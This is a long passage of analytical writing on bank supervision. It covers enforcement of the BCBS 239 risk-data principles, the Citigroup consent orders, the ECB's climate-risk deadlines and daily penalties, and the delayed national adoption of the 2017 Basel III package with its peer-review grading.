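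A letter only requires a bank to do the work it describes, but a capital add-on costs the bank money for as long as it lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has risk-weighted assets of 500 billion and its supervisor raises its capital requirement by a quarter of a percentage point. The bank must then hold another 1.25 billion of shareholders' money. If that money costs six percentage points a year more than borrowing would, the add-on costs the bank 75 million a year until the supervisor removes it. An add-on can therefore influence a board's decisions more than a single fine of 75 million, because the bank pays that amount again for each year it puts off the repair.

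The Basel Committee found that supervisors largely relied on the less forceful measures available to them. They "only very rarely" used those with a significant impact on a bank, even though several banks had made little progress. The Committee recommended that, where a bank had made too little progress on serious, long-standing faults, supervisors consider capital add-ons, limits on dividends or business, and fines.

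That recommendation is itself a principle. The Committee did not say how long a fault must last to count as long-standing, or how much progress is enough. It asked supervisors only to "consider" acting, so a supervisor could follow the advice without ever imposing a capital add-on.

Supervisors in countries that never wrote BCBS 239 into their own framework had no national text on risk data to enforce. They could still criticise a bank's data, but they could compel a change only through a more general power, such as requiring sound risk management.

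### The ECB's follow-up since 2016

By June 2019, more than three years after the January 2016 deadline for the largest banks, the ECB's main public steps on risk data had been a thematic review and a letter. The review began in 2016 and covered risk data at 25 banks. In May 2018 the ECB reported that their implementation of the principles was unsatisfactory. The June 2019 letter went to all the banks under the ECB's direct supervision and urged them to make substantial and timely improvements.

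The ECB then ran a campaign of on-site inspections from 2022 to 2024, followed by targeted reviews in 2024. According to its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, these exposed weaknesses in data governance (including board involvement), in data infrastructure and IT architecture, and in the accuracy and integrity of data. The first three principles of BCBS 239 cover these areas. Banks had reported trouble with all three in their self-assessments a decade earlier, so the inspections mostly provided better evidence of problems that banks and supervisors already knew about.

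In May 2024 the ECB made the principles more specific in its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. The guide extended banks' programmes to cover financial and supervisory reports as well as internal risk reports, along with important risk indicators and models. It also made board members responsible for the work. For data lineage, the ECB asked banks to trace individual data items from the point where staff first enter them.

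The guide, published eleven years after the principles and eight years after the deadline, therefore specified some of what the 2013 text had left to each bank. A bank that had read the principles narrowly and thought it had met them could now see that its supervisor disagreed. But the guide is a supervisory expectation, a published statement of what a supervisor wants to see. It is not binding in itself, so a bank that falls short of it has not necessarily broken a law.

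The ECB took a firmer line later that year. Its priorities for 2025–27 (ECB, 2024) singled out risk data as an area where banks still had to correct known faults in good time, despite long engagement with supervisors. That December its Supervisory Board approved a strategy for all the banks the ECB supervises. The strategy started with bank boards' accountability for risk data and was to move on to other expectations, including data quality management and IT architecture. It also included a defined process for escalation, the steps from letter to order to penalty that a supervisor takes when a bank does not correct a fault.

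Every year the ECB scores each bank on its risks and controls in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). The average score for risk data was no better in 2025 than in 2024, and the ECB described banks' progress in fixing structural faults as slow.

The flat score is weak evidence against the new strategy, which was less than a year old when the ECB published the results. Banks cannot replace their databases in that time, and the strategy dealt first with boards, whose closer attention would take even longer to show up in the data. The ECB may also have marked more strictly once it had a detailed guide, which could hide some improvement. The score is better evidence about the earlier years, because after reviews, letters and inspections since 2016, banks still had enough serious faults for the ECB to need a new strategy. The score also covers a different group of banks from the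 Basel Committee's counts, since the ECB directly supervises more than a hundred banks and only a few of them are G-SIBs.

By 2025 the ECB was making some use of stronger tools. Its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) reports that, in that annual review, the ECB used legally binding measures against severe weaknesses its inspections had found. Such a measure orders one named bank to act by a set date. The ECB also said it was ready to impose enforcement measures where banks had not adequately corrected old faults. It had already done so over climate risk, with a daily penalty in November 2025 that Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement* describes as the ECB's first disclosed penalty of the kind.

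On 19 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027 and that its priorities would focus on banks' financial and operational resilience. It published *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) the same day. The previous year's priorities had placed risk data under operational resilience. Requirements can stay broadly stable even if an individual bank receives an add-on, but the stability makes it unlikely that the ECB has begun to use extra capital widely to press banks to improve their risk data.

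### Citigroup under formal orders

American regulators went much further with Citigroup, one of the G-SIBs. On 7 October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the group's main subsidiary, Citibank, $400 million. The OCC cited a long-standing failure to establish effective risk management, data governance and internal controls. It also ordered Citibank to correct these faults and to seek OCC clearance before making any significant acquisition. If progress was too slow, the OCC could restrict the bank's business further or require changes among its senior managers and directors.

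The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, issued its own order on the same day but did not impose a fine. It said Citigroup had not adequately corrected problems that the regulator had already identified, including problems with the quality of its data. Both were consent orders, which a bank agrees to instead of contesting the case. Such orders are public and legally binding.

Citigroup then had to submit plans with dates to its regulators, who could measure its progress against them. In July 2024 the OCC fined Citibank another $75 million because the bank had missed milestones and had not made enough lasting progress. The Federal Reserve fined the group $60.6 million for violating the 2020 order. It found that Citigroup had made too little progress on data quality and had failed to put in place temporary controls to manage the risk. The OCC acknowledged that the bank had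 made meaningful progress overall but said weaknesses persisted, particularly in data.

The OCC also amended its order to require Citibank to set up a process for checking that it was giving the work enough resources. Despite a $400 million fine and almost four years under a public order, Citibank had not satisfied the OCC that it was putting enough into the repair. The Basel Committee had found that this kind of shortfall, in money and attention, was one of the causes of delay among G-SIBs generally.

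The OCC withdrew the 2024 amendment in December 2025, which suggests that it was more satisfied on that point. The 2020 orders were still in force at the end of that year, more than five years after the regulators issued them and almost ten years after the BCBS 239 deadline.

The fines were small relative to Citigroup's profit. The first came to less than 4 per cent of the group's profit of about $11 billion in 2020, and the two in 2024 together came to about 1 per cent of that year's profit. The need for clearance before acquisitions, the threat to managers' jobs and the public record of failure may have mattered more to the board, though nobody outside the bank can separate their effects.

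### Why supervisors held back

The Basel Committee gives confidentiality as one reason supervisors rarely publish reports on banks' compliance. Supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks secret, partly so that banks will speak openly and partly so that a bad finding does not start a run. Secrecy removes an easy way to put pressure on banks, because investors and customers cannot penalise a bank for a rating they never see. Confidentiality doesn't explain why capital add-ons were so rare, since a supervisor can impose one without publishing the reasons.

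A better explanation is that supervisors often had no clear breach to cite. The penalties that the ECB and national authorities report each year are for breaches of prudential requirements, the binding rules on banks' soundness. To fine a bank for slow reports, a supervisor has to show that the bank broke such a requirement, and the bank's lawyers can easily dispute what "in a timely manner" means. The supervisor can avoid that dispute by first issuing a binding decision that sets a task and a deadline, because missing the deadline is a clear breach.

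The vague wording of BCBS 239 made fines harder to defend, but the Citigroup case suggests that this obstacle delays enforcement more than it prevents it. The OCC based its 2020 fine on "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, a phrase at least as vague as anything in BCBS 239. American law allows regulators to issue orders and fines on that ground, so they did not need a precise rule on data. The 2024 fines were easier to justify because by then the bank was subject to an order and milestones written for it. European supervisors also have general powers to require sound risk management. Supervisors who were willing to issue orders could have set precise requirements for each bank.

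Supervisors may also fear harming the bank. A public order can alarm depositors and lenders, and a fine takes money that the bank could have spent on its systems. Citigroup had no funding crisis after its orders, although a large, well-capitalised bank is an easy case. The concern is reasonable for a weak bank and can sometimes justify avoiding a heavy public penalty, but it is a poor reason for leaving the other measures almost unused for years. A limit on dividends keeps money inside the bank, and a capital add-on leaves it better able to absorb losses.

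Competing priorities probably explain more of the delay. For 2026–28 the ECB also planned work on lending standards, new capital rules, climate risk, cyberattacks, cloud providers and banks' use of AI, along with a stress test on geopolitical risk. Poor risk data rarely causes a visible loss in a year without a crisis, so supervisors can postpone work on it more easily than work on bad loans.

Supervisors also have a very large backlog of open measures, which are corrective actions they have asked banks to take. *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026), an article in the ECB's supervision newsletter, reports around 12,000 outstanding measures at the end of 2025, or about 100 for each large bank. They range from trivial to very serious. In 2025 the ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it opened, and at that rate it would need ten years to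 clear the backlog.

With 100 requests open, a bank's managers must choose which to take seriously, and a supervisor can't threaten a penalty over each. The ECB has responded by dropping much of its follow-up on minor faults. Since 2025, banks have been able to close low-severity measures themselves without sending in documents. In August 2026, Narring and colleagues announced a one-off review of all open measures, starting that October. Supervisors could use it to stop pursuing measures of limited importance. The ECB wants to concentrate on the most serious faults and to escalate more readily when banks don't correct them.

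This could help or hurt the work on risk data. Severe findings should get more attention, and a bank with fewer trivial requests to answer has more staff to work on its databases. But poor data often consists of many small faults, such as a missing client code or an undocumented spreadsheet, and each may look minor on its own. If a bank closes such findings itself, no outsider confirms that the faults were fixed. Supervisors will also consider a finding's age in the review, but an old finding may be either obsolete or one the bank never dealt with.

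### Whether force speeds up the work

Pressure from supervisors could have reduced the delay caused by late starts, inadequate budgets and inattentive boards, though the work itself would have caused some delay whatever the penalty.

Suppose a bank needs six years to rebuild its data systems with full funding. Without pressure from its supervisor, it spends two years deciding what to do and then takes nine years because it has too few staff. If it begins in 2013, it finishes in 2024. If its supervisor forces it to start at once and fund the work fully, it finishes in 2019, five years sooner but still about three years after a deadline of January 2016. In this invented example, a supervisor that imposed heavy fines in 2016 would have been punishing the bank partly for missing a deadline it could not have met.

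Citigroup's experience is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The bank's slow compliance after the orders does not show that enforcement makes little difference to a job of this size. Regulators issue such orders to banks with serious and persistent faults, so Citigroup would probably have been slower than other banks in any case. The orders also came more than four years after the deadline, when the bank's systems and habits were well established. Its experience shows roughly how long a very large bank may need to catch up under pressure, but not how much earlier it would have finished if the pressure had begun in 2013.

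A bank under threat may also focus on meeting the deadline instead of fixing its data systems, and pass the next test with figures that staff have compiled by hand. Regulators can reduce this risk by setting milestones for the repair itself, such as retiring a particular database, and by inspecting the result. This work takes skilled staff, and a supervisor with thousands of open measures may not be able to spare them.

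Nobody has a good comparison for judging how much force would have helped. Supervisors used strong measures so rarely that few banks experienced them, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from matching the measures each bank faced to its rating. The Basel Committee had little record of strong measures to examine, so its call for more force rests on the disappointing results of mild ones. A fairer test would need a supervisor that ordered many banks early on to comply by a set date and penalized delay.

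## The European Central Bank's climate-risk deadlines

The ECB came close to running such a test on climate risk. Starting in 2020, it gave large euro-area banks a non-binding guide, then set deadlines for specific steps, and then issued binding decisions with daily penalties for banks that fell behind. It had been pressing largely the same banks for better risk data since 2016. By the ECB's own measure, the banks' handling of climate risk improved sharply within about two years of getting deadlines.

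Climate change can cost a bank money in two main ways. A flood may damage the houses that secure its mortgages (physical risk), or a carbon tax may leave a cement maker unable to repay its loans (transition risk). The ECB also asked banks to consider environmental risks such as the loss of biodiversity.

### From a guide to three dates

*Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* (Elderson, 2025) traces the campaign back to 2019, when less than a quarter of euro-area banks had demonstrably considered what climate change meant for their risk management. Frank Elderson is vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, so this is an insider's account. In 2020 the ECB published a guide to how it expected banks to manage and disclose these risks, which, like its later guide on risk data, was not binding. In 2021 the ECB had banks assess themselves, and only half concluded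 that they were materially exposed.

In 2022 the ECB ran a climate stress test, which estimates a bank's losses under a bad scenario, and reviewed the practices of 107 large banks. The ECB (2022) reported that 85 per cent of banks had at least basic practices in most areas, but 96 per cent had blind spots in identifying their risks. Most were waiting to see what would happen. Some had made long-term commitments without interim targets, or set targets too loose to affect current business much.

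Up to this point, the climate campaign resembled the one on risk data, with broad expectations, self-assessments and a disappointing review. The ECB had followed the risk-data review with a letter urging banks to make timely improvements. After the climate review, it sent each bank a letter with a timetable specific to that bank, and published the latest date by which it expected banks to complete each of three steps.

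| Latest date | Minimum the ECB expected | Binding decisions that followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sort climate and environmental risks into categories and fully assess their effect on the bank's activities | 28, of which 22 provided for a daily penalty |
| End of 2023 | Include these risks in governance, strategy and risk management | 9, all providing for a daily penalty |
| End of 2024 | Meet all remaining expectations in the 2020 guide, including in stress tests and in the bank's own calculation of how much capital it needs | 1 in 2025 that provided for a daily penalty, though it concerned the identification of risks |

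The ECB put the steps in the order banks need to do the work. A bank cannot sensibly limit its lending in flood-prone areas until it knows how much it has already lent there, so the ECB first asked for a materiality assessment, an analysis of which risks could seriously affect the bank and where. A team of specialists can produce one in months. BCBS 239 did not set intermediate steps like these for banks.

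The dates worked like rules, but the content of each step was still a principle. The ECB asked for "adequate" categories and a "full" assessment, and it set no pass mark for either.

The ECB had also begun to put some pressure on banks before the first deadline. In its 2022 annual review, it imposed binding requirements about climate risk on more than 30 banks. That year's climate exercises also changed the supervisory scores of a small number of banks, and those scores influence how much capital a bank must hold.

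### How a missed date became a daily penalty

A bank that missed a date in its letter did not owe anything, because the letter stated only an expectation. The penalty came later, by these steps:

1. The ECB issued a binding decision that told the bank what to correct and gave it a new date. In most cases the decision also provided for a daily penalty.
2. If the bank met the new date, it paid nothing.
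3. If it did not, the penalty accrued for each day until the bank complied, for up to six months.
4. The ECB examined the bank's work, heard its side, and set and published the total. The bank could then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can change the amount.

Ugena (2025), in *ECB's enforcement framework*, distinguished these periodic penalty payments from the ECB's ordinary fines, which punish a breach. A bank can stop the daily penalty from growing by complying. The procedure is also simpler, because the case does not have to go through the independent unit that investigates suspected breaches before the ECB imposes a fine. Ugena, one of the ECB's senior lawyers, acknowledged that periodic penalties had played a limited role so far and argued for using them more.

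*Article 4a Specific rules regarding the upper limits of sanctions* (2015), as reproduced by Better Regulation, caps the penalty at 5 per cent of a bank's average daily turnover for each day of the breach. A bank with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, would owe at most €500,000 a day, and about €91 million if the breach lasted the full six months. That total is 2.5 per cent of its annual turnover, a quarter of the 10 per cent that the ECB can impose as a fine.

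The two penalties published by February 2026 were far smaller. The ECB (2025) charged the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650, or about €2,887 a day, for being 65 full days late in improving its materiality assessment. A decision of 1 December 2023 had set the deadline at 31 March 2024.

The ECB (2026) then charged the French bank Crédit Agricole €7,551,050. The ECB's decision of 8 February 2024 had set a deadline of 31 May, and the bank missed it by 75 full days, so the charge was about €100,681 a day. This is 35 times ABANCA's rate, but Crédit Agricole is a much larger bank, and the ECB considers daily turnover as well as the length and seriousness of the breach.

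Crédit Agricole and ABANCA both paid less than a tenth of the legal maximum, which depends on a bank's turnover. Crédit Agricole's charge of €100,681 a day would be the maximum for a bank with an annual turnover of about €735 million, but its turnover is tens of billions. ABANCA's charge would be the maximum for a bank with a turnover of about €21 million, and its turnover is more than €1 billion. In mid-2024, when as many as four banks reportedly faced penalties, the Irish Examiner's *Banks told to brace for ECB fines after mismanaging climate risk* predicted that the penalties would be largely symbolic, which was true of the amounts these two banks paid.

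AFP's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures* (2026) reports that Crédit Agricole responded with "incomprehension". The bank said the fine related to only a small part of its work, that climate risk was "immaterial" for the group as a whole, and that it had missed the deadline because providing the detail the ECB wanted took extensive work.

The bank's point about materiality is a weak defence for the period of the breach. In *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026), the ECB called the breach material because it left the bank without a proper basis for identifying whether it faced serious climate risks, a question the bank could not settle by assertion. The bank's complaint about detail is more reasonable, because a materiality assessment can always be finer and the published notices do not specify how fine this one had to be. The binding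 decision set a deadline, but the bank and the ECB could still disagree about how much work was needed to meet it.

### Banks' practices in 2022 and 2024

Elderson compared the practices of the ECB's banks at the end of 2024 with those it had found in the 2022 review:

| Most advanced practices the bank had in place | 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Basic, for at least some exposures | 54% | 17% |
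| Emerging, for at least some exposures | 18% | 22% |
| Leading, for at least some exposures | 3% | 56% |

By mid-2025 all banks had also included climate risk in their stress tests, compared with 41 per cent in 2022, and more than 90 per cent considered themselves materially exposed to it.

The share of banks with at least basic practices in 2022 is slightly uncertain. The table implies 75 per cent, but the ECB's announcement that year gave 85 per cent for "most areas", evidently because the banks were counted differently. The overall picture is much the same with either figure, because the largest change is at the top of the scale.

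The ECB graded banks' 2024 practices by what had counted as basic, emerging or leading in 2022. Using fixed criteria makes the two years easier to compare than the Basel Committee's ratings on risk data. But in a young field it also makes banks look more advanced than they are, because a method that only a few banks used in 2022 may have become ordinary by 2024.

The phrase "for at least some exposures" matters more. A bank that has lent €100 billion would count as having leading practices if it used a leading method to estimate flood damage on €5 billion of commercial property, even if it ignored flooding in the rest of its lending. Elderson noted this limitation. Banks often applied sound practices to only some of their portfolios, regions or types of risk, and did not always fully consider mortgages, which make up a large part of their business.

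The shortfall was greatest in the work due by the end of 2024. The ECB had asked each bank to fully integrate climate risk into its internal assessment of its capital needs. In July 2025, three-quarters of banks still did not cover all their material climate and environmental risks in that assessment, and only a third explicitly included climate risk in their capital plans. The ECB had based its binding decisions on a lower threshold, which Elderson called the "foundational elements". A bank could meet that threshold and still fall well short of the 2020 guide.

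### How much the deadlines explain

The penalty payments cannot have caused any of this improvement. The ECB announced the first one in November 2025, almost a year after the period the figures cover. If ABANCA's 65 days ran without a break, the bank had complied by early June 2024, about 17 months before the announcement. Any effect of enforcement on banks' practices by the end of 2024 must have come from the threat of a penalty, or from the binding decisions and the closer attention that came with them.

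Banks had also made progress before they had any dates to meet. The share that had done at least something about climate risk rose from less than a quarter in 2019 to around three-quarters in 2022, although the ECB measured the two years differently. The guide and the reviews may have been enough to get most banks started. Banks had other reasons to act, including EU rules on climate reporting and a revised banking law that would require them, from 2026, to plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy.

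The banks that received binding decisions provide better evidence, because each had already missed a deadline set in a letter. In its annual report on 2025, the ECB counted 37 such decisions in 2023 and 2024, 31 of which provided for daily penalties, and said that the banks complied before the new deadline in the vast majority of cases. It handled enforcement proceedings against only two banks in 2025. Most of the managers who had missed a deadline with no legal force therefore met the binding one that followed. They could easily see which of their bank's open supervisory requests would cost money every day if missed.

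Some of these banks may have been only a few months behind and would have finished anyway. The second deadline also gave banks more time and a more exact account of what was missing, either of which could have helped without a penalty. Six of the first 28 decisions did not include a penalty. Comparing those six banks with the other 22 could show what the penalty added, but the ECB's statement about compliance does not separate the two groups.

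The fall from 28 decisions at the first step to nine at the second is harder to interpret. The ECB announced the first decisions in November 2023, so by the end of that year banks knew it would follow up on missed deadlines. But the second step required banks to include climate risk in several parts of their management, and the ECB issued decisions only to outliers that lacked the basic elements. The lower number may reflect better work by the banks, a lenient threshold, or both.

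No outside examiner has checked these results. The ECB designed the campaign, judged whether banks had met its expectations and published the figures, which Elderson presented as evidence that its strategy worked. The ECB therefore had a reason to choose a flattering measure. However, it disclosed the main weaknesses of its own chart and publicly penalised one of the euro area's largest banks, even though the penalty could make the campaign look less successful. The 2022 review also covered 79 smaller banks under national supervisors. Grading those banks again on the same scale would allow a rough comparison, though small banks differ from large ones in more than their supervisor.

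### Climate risk and risk data compared

The two campaigns' results differ partly because the authorities counted differently. The Basel Committee counted only banks that fully complied on risk data, which was 6 per cent in 2022, whereas the ECB's figure of 56 per cent included any bank with leading practices in at least one area. If the ECB had counted only banks that covered every material climate risk in their capital assessments, at most 25 per cent would have passed, and probably fewer once it added its other expectations. If the Basel Committee had counted every bank with at least one excellent risk report, its figure would have been much higher than 6 per cent.

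The tasks also differed in how much work they required. Crédit Agricole finished its assessment 75 days late, but a large bank that has to replace its databases can be late by years. Climate work ran into the same data problems when it depended on collecting data from across the bank. In 2024 the ECB asked banks for detailed climate data, such as the energy ratings of the homes that secured their loans and the emissions of the companies they lent to. In its annual report for that year, the ECB said that many banks had difficulty reporting such data explicitly, although some showed that it was feasible.

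Even after these allowances, banks started sooner on climate risk than on risk data, and the ECB reacted sooner when they did not. It was issuing binding decisions on climate risk within a year of the first missed date. On risk data, it imposed binding requirements on seven banks after a targeted review in 2024, eight years after the deadline for the largest banks. By then only 5 per cent of banks had no climate practices at all. Both campaigns began with broad, non-binding principles, so principles do not by themselves cause a slow start. A supervisor can keep the broad wording and still require a first piece of work by a set date.

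The evidence does not cover slow work such as rebuilding data systems. A daily penalty stops accruing after six months, so it suits tasks that a bank can finish in months. If the ECB set a single date for a bank to rebuild its data systems, the bank would owe no more for being four years late than for being six months late, unless the ECB issued further decisions or a fine. To keep up the pressure, the ECB would have to set a separate date for each part of the rebuilding.

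In 2025 the ECB began to do something similar with risk data. A new escalation process required banks with poor data to provide timelines and interim milestones for fixing it. The ECB's annual report for that year describes gradual progress. Senior managers had taken responsibility for risk data and banks had corrected some old faults, but they had not finished the work on their systems.

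## Basel III: detailed rules, agreed dates and review by other countries

The final Basel III package had detailed rules and agreed dates but was also slow to be implemented, which suggests that vague wording was not the main reason banks were slow to improve their risk data. Basel III is the set of capital and liquidity standards that the Basel Committee wrote after the financial crisis. The final package, agreed in December 2017, consists largely of formulas and percentages, and members were due to apply it from January 2022. In early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule, and the EU was preparing to put off one part until 2030.

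### What the 2017 package requires

A bank must hold capital, or shareholders' money, equal to a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. It can calculate these assets with standard formulas, which give each type of loan a fixed weight, or with its own statistical models if its supervisor approves them. Banks' own models usually produce a lower total, and the results differed between banks more than regulators had intended.

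The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) lists the main changes:

- New standard formulas for loans and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and similar mishaps.
- An end to banks' own models for operational risk, and for the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party's credit weakens.
- Limits on banks' own models for borrowers that rarely default, such as large companies.
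- An extra capital requirement for G-SIBs that ignores risk weights.
- An output floor, which stops a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure.

Separate rules cover the trading book, the securities and derivatives a bank holds for trading. The Committee published these rules in 2016 and revised them in 2019.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed the output floor in the consultation paper *CP16/22*. Under its method, a bank's risk-weighted assets are the higher of the figure from its own models and 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard formulas. Suppose the models give 60 billion and the formulas give 100 billion. The bank must then use 72.5 billion. If its capital requirement is 10 per cent, it needs 7.25 billion of capital instead of 6 billion. Without its own models it would need 10 billion, so the models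 can save it at most 27.5 per cent, the limit that the Bundesbank (2018) gave for any bank. If the models had given 80 billion, the floor would have made no difference.

The floor was to rise in steps over five years, from 50 per cent in 2022 to 72.5 per cent in 2027, according to ING, the Dutch bank. The bank in the example would need no extra capital until the floor passed 60 per cent.

*Basel III Finally Finalized*, by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, reported that the floor was expected to determine the capital requirement of about 20 per cent of banks, many of them in Europe. *Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp* applied the full floor to the severe downturn in a European stress test. The floor would have added more than €500 billion to the risk-weighted assets of 64 banks and cut their average capital ratio by 0.7 percentage points.

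### The timetable in December 2026

| | Main package starts | Trading-book rules start | Output floor reaches 72.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in 2017 | January 2022 | January 2022, moved from 2019 | January 2027 |
| Deferred in 2020 | January 2023 | January 2023 | January 2028 |
| EU | January 2025 | 2030, under the Commission's June 2026 plan | January 2030 |
| Britain | January 2027, as set in January 2025 | January 2027, with banks' own models planned for 2028 | January 2030 |
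| United States | No final rule | No final rule | Regulators rejected the floor |
| Canada | 2023 | Banks' 2024 financial year | No date, after a pause at 67.5% |

The first delay applied to all members. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) moved every date back by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic. Hong Kong changed its dates to match, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Deferral of Basel III implementation and HKMA's supervisory actions* records. The Committee's oversight body said in both 2017 and 2020 that it expected "full, timely and consistent implementation".

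After that, countries set their own dates. The EU applied the main package two years after the deferred date but left out the trading-book rules. It had already postponed those rules twice when the European Commission announced a further three-year delay in June 2026. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto the plan. Under the plan, the trading-book rules would not apply in full until eleven years after their original date. Britain first proposed to start the main package in January 2025 and then moved the date three times.

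In 2017 the American banking agencies supported the package but promised only to "consider how to appropriately apply" it (Davis Polk, 2017). They did not propose rules to implement it until July 2023, more than five years later. In March 2026 they withdrew that proposal and issued three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

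*Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators also rejected the output floor, which left the EU with difficult decisions about its own. The Committee accepts that a country can comply without using banks' own models, and a floor would then have nothing to limit. But the American rules still allow such models in the trading book.

Canada's supervisor began applying the main package early, in 2023, but in February 2025 it postponed any more increases in the floor until further notice.

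The Committee's oversight body gives a more favourable picture. It says that about 75 per cent of member jurisdictions "have now implemented, or will shortly implement," the standards (quoted in Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*). This figure includes countries that have yet to start, and it counts the United States, home to several of the world's largest banks, as a single jurisdiction.

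### Why governments held back

Some of the delay came from the detail in the rules. In 2017 the oversight body said it was moving the trading-book date from 2019 to 2022 to give banks time to build systems and the Committee time to review its calibration of the formulas. A broad principle about trading risk would have had no formulas to calibrate.

The detailed rules also let banks work out roughly what the package would cost them and argue over each part. *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, reported an estimate that the package would raise European banks' capital requirements by 12.9 per cent overall, based on data from the end of 2015. Governments bargained for their own banks too, and the level of the output floor was settled last. The German regulator BaFin, in *Basel III global framework*, described the negotiations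 as intensive and difficult, and noted that the compromise included many important German positions. ING's first impression was that the package was somewhat less severe for banks than they had feared.

The bargaining continued when countries wrote the package into national rules. American banks and their trade groups campaigned against the 2023 proposal, including with television advertisements. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the agencies estimated that the 2023 version would raise capital requirements by 16 per cent for the affected banking groups, and that the 2024 version would raise them by 9 per cent for G-SIBs. The two figures cover different groups of banks, but the agencies did weaken the proposal. Lobbying may have worked, although some Federal Reserve officials had also objected on the merits, and the administration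 changed before the 2026 version.

Governments also feared putting their own banks at a disadvantage. The European Commission said it was delaying the trading-book rules to see how the United States and Britain would apply the same standards. Britain was also watching the United States. In September 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the British regulator was having difficulty keeping up with American changes. Market risk experts thought small differences in the American rules together gave banks more reason to use their own models.

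This kind of waiting can stall a standard that every country wants. Suppose two financial centres each gain 3 if both adopt a rule and 1 if neither does. If only one adopts it, that centre gains nothing and the other gains 2 by attracting some of the first centre's business. Each centre does best by copying the other, because it gains 3 rather than 2 by adopting if the other adopts, and 1 rather than 0 by waiting if the other waits. An agreed date helps them adopt together, but if one seems likely to miss it, the other has a reason to wait too. If a centre gained 4 instead of 2 by waiting while the other adopted, it would do better to wait whatever the other did, and an agreed date would achieve nothing without some penalty.

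The EU went ahead with the rules on ordinary lending while the United States had no final rule, but it delayed those on trading. This may be because a bank can move a trading desk from Paris to New York far more easily than it can move a portfolio of French mortgages. Both sets of rules were detailed and came from the same committee, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain why only one took effect.

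Waiting also gave countries and banks time to seek changes to the rules. In May 2026 the Commission was planning permanent changes to the trading-book rules to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). By December, dealers were asking for a new parameter to recognise the benefit of spreading risk across different types of asset (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). Such technical requests may be justified, but each one gives banks another reason to delay building systems for the existing version.

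### Countries reviewing countries

The Basel Committee cannot order a country to adopt its standards, so it relies on peer review, in which officials from some countries assess another country's rules. It set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) for this purpose in 2012. The Basel Committee's *RCAP* describes three kinds of work: monitoring whether members adopt standards on time, comparing their rules with the standards, and checking whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios consistently. To monitor adoption dates, the Committee relies on members' own reports.

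The comparison of rules takes about a year. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), it works as follows:

1. The country assesses its own rules, and agrees the scope of the review and a sample of banks with the team leader, usually a senior official from another member's authority. The sample normally covers at least 60 per cent of the relevant banking assets.
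2. A team of experts who are independent of the country goes through the standard line by line, with two assessors for each part. They look for differences in substance, so different words can pass if they achieve the same result.
3. The team estimates how much each gap affects the ratios of the sample banks, now and in the next three years, and uses its judgment where it cannot calculate the effect.
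4. The country comments on the draft. It can also amend its rules, and the team takes into account any amendment that the country issues before a cut-off date.
5. A separate team of reviewers checks the draft, and the Committee approves and publishes the report. If members disagree, the report records minority views in a footnote.

The report gives a grade to each part of the rules and an overall grade:

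| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Even a review of detailed rules involves judgment, because the team has to decide where "limited" ends and "significant" begins. The handbook restricts that judgment. Assessors cannot offset a weak rule in one area with a strict rule in another, and they would not normally set the overall grade more than one step above the worst grade for any part.

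The Committee announces a bad grade in a press release, and later reviews normally revisit the faults listed in the report. A bad grade carries no fine or loss of membership, so the pressure comes from publicity and from other governments, which may doubt that the country's banks are competing on fair terms.

In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One serious fault was an exemption for derivatives with clients such as manufacturers and pension funds. EU banks did not have to hold capital against the risk that these contracts would lose value because the client's credit weakened. The exemption kept hedging cheaper for such clients. The EU kept it in the package that took effect in 2025, so ten years of publicity had not outweighed the benefit to European companies.

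Britain received a better grade in December 2025. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025), reviewers found its rules largely compliant with the standards on stable funding and on large exposures, the second of which limits how much a bank can lend to a single client. Those standards were due in 2018 and 2019. A review this late can identify gaps in a country's rules, but it can't do much to make the country adopt the standards on time.

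RCAP may have more influence before it publishes a grade than after. A country that sees an unfavorable draft has a few months to correct its rules. If it needs more time to make a worthwhile amendment, the team leader can recommend postponing the report, usually by up to three months. The published reports list the corrections that countries make during their reviews.

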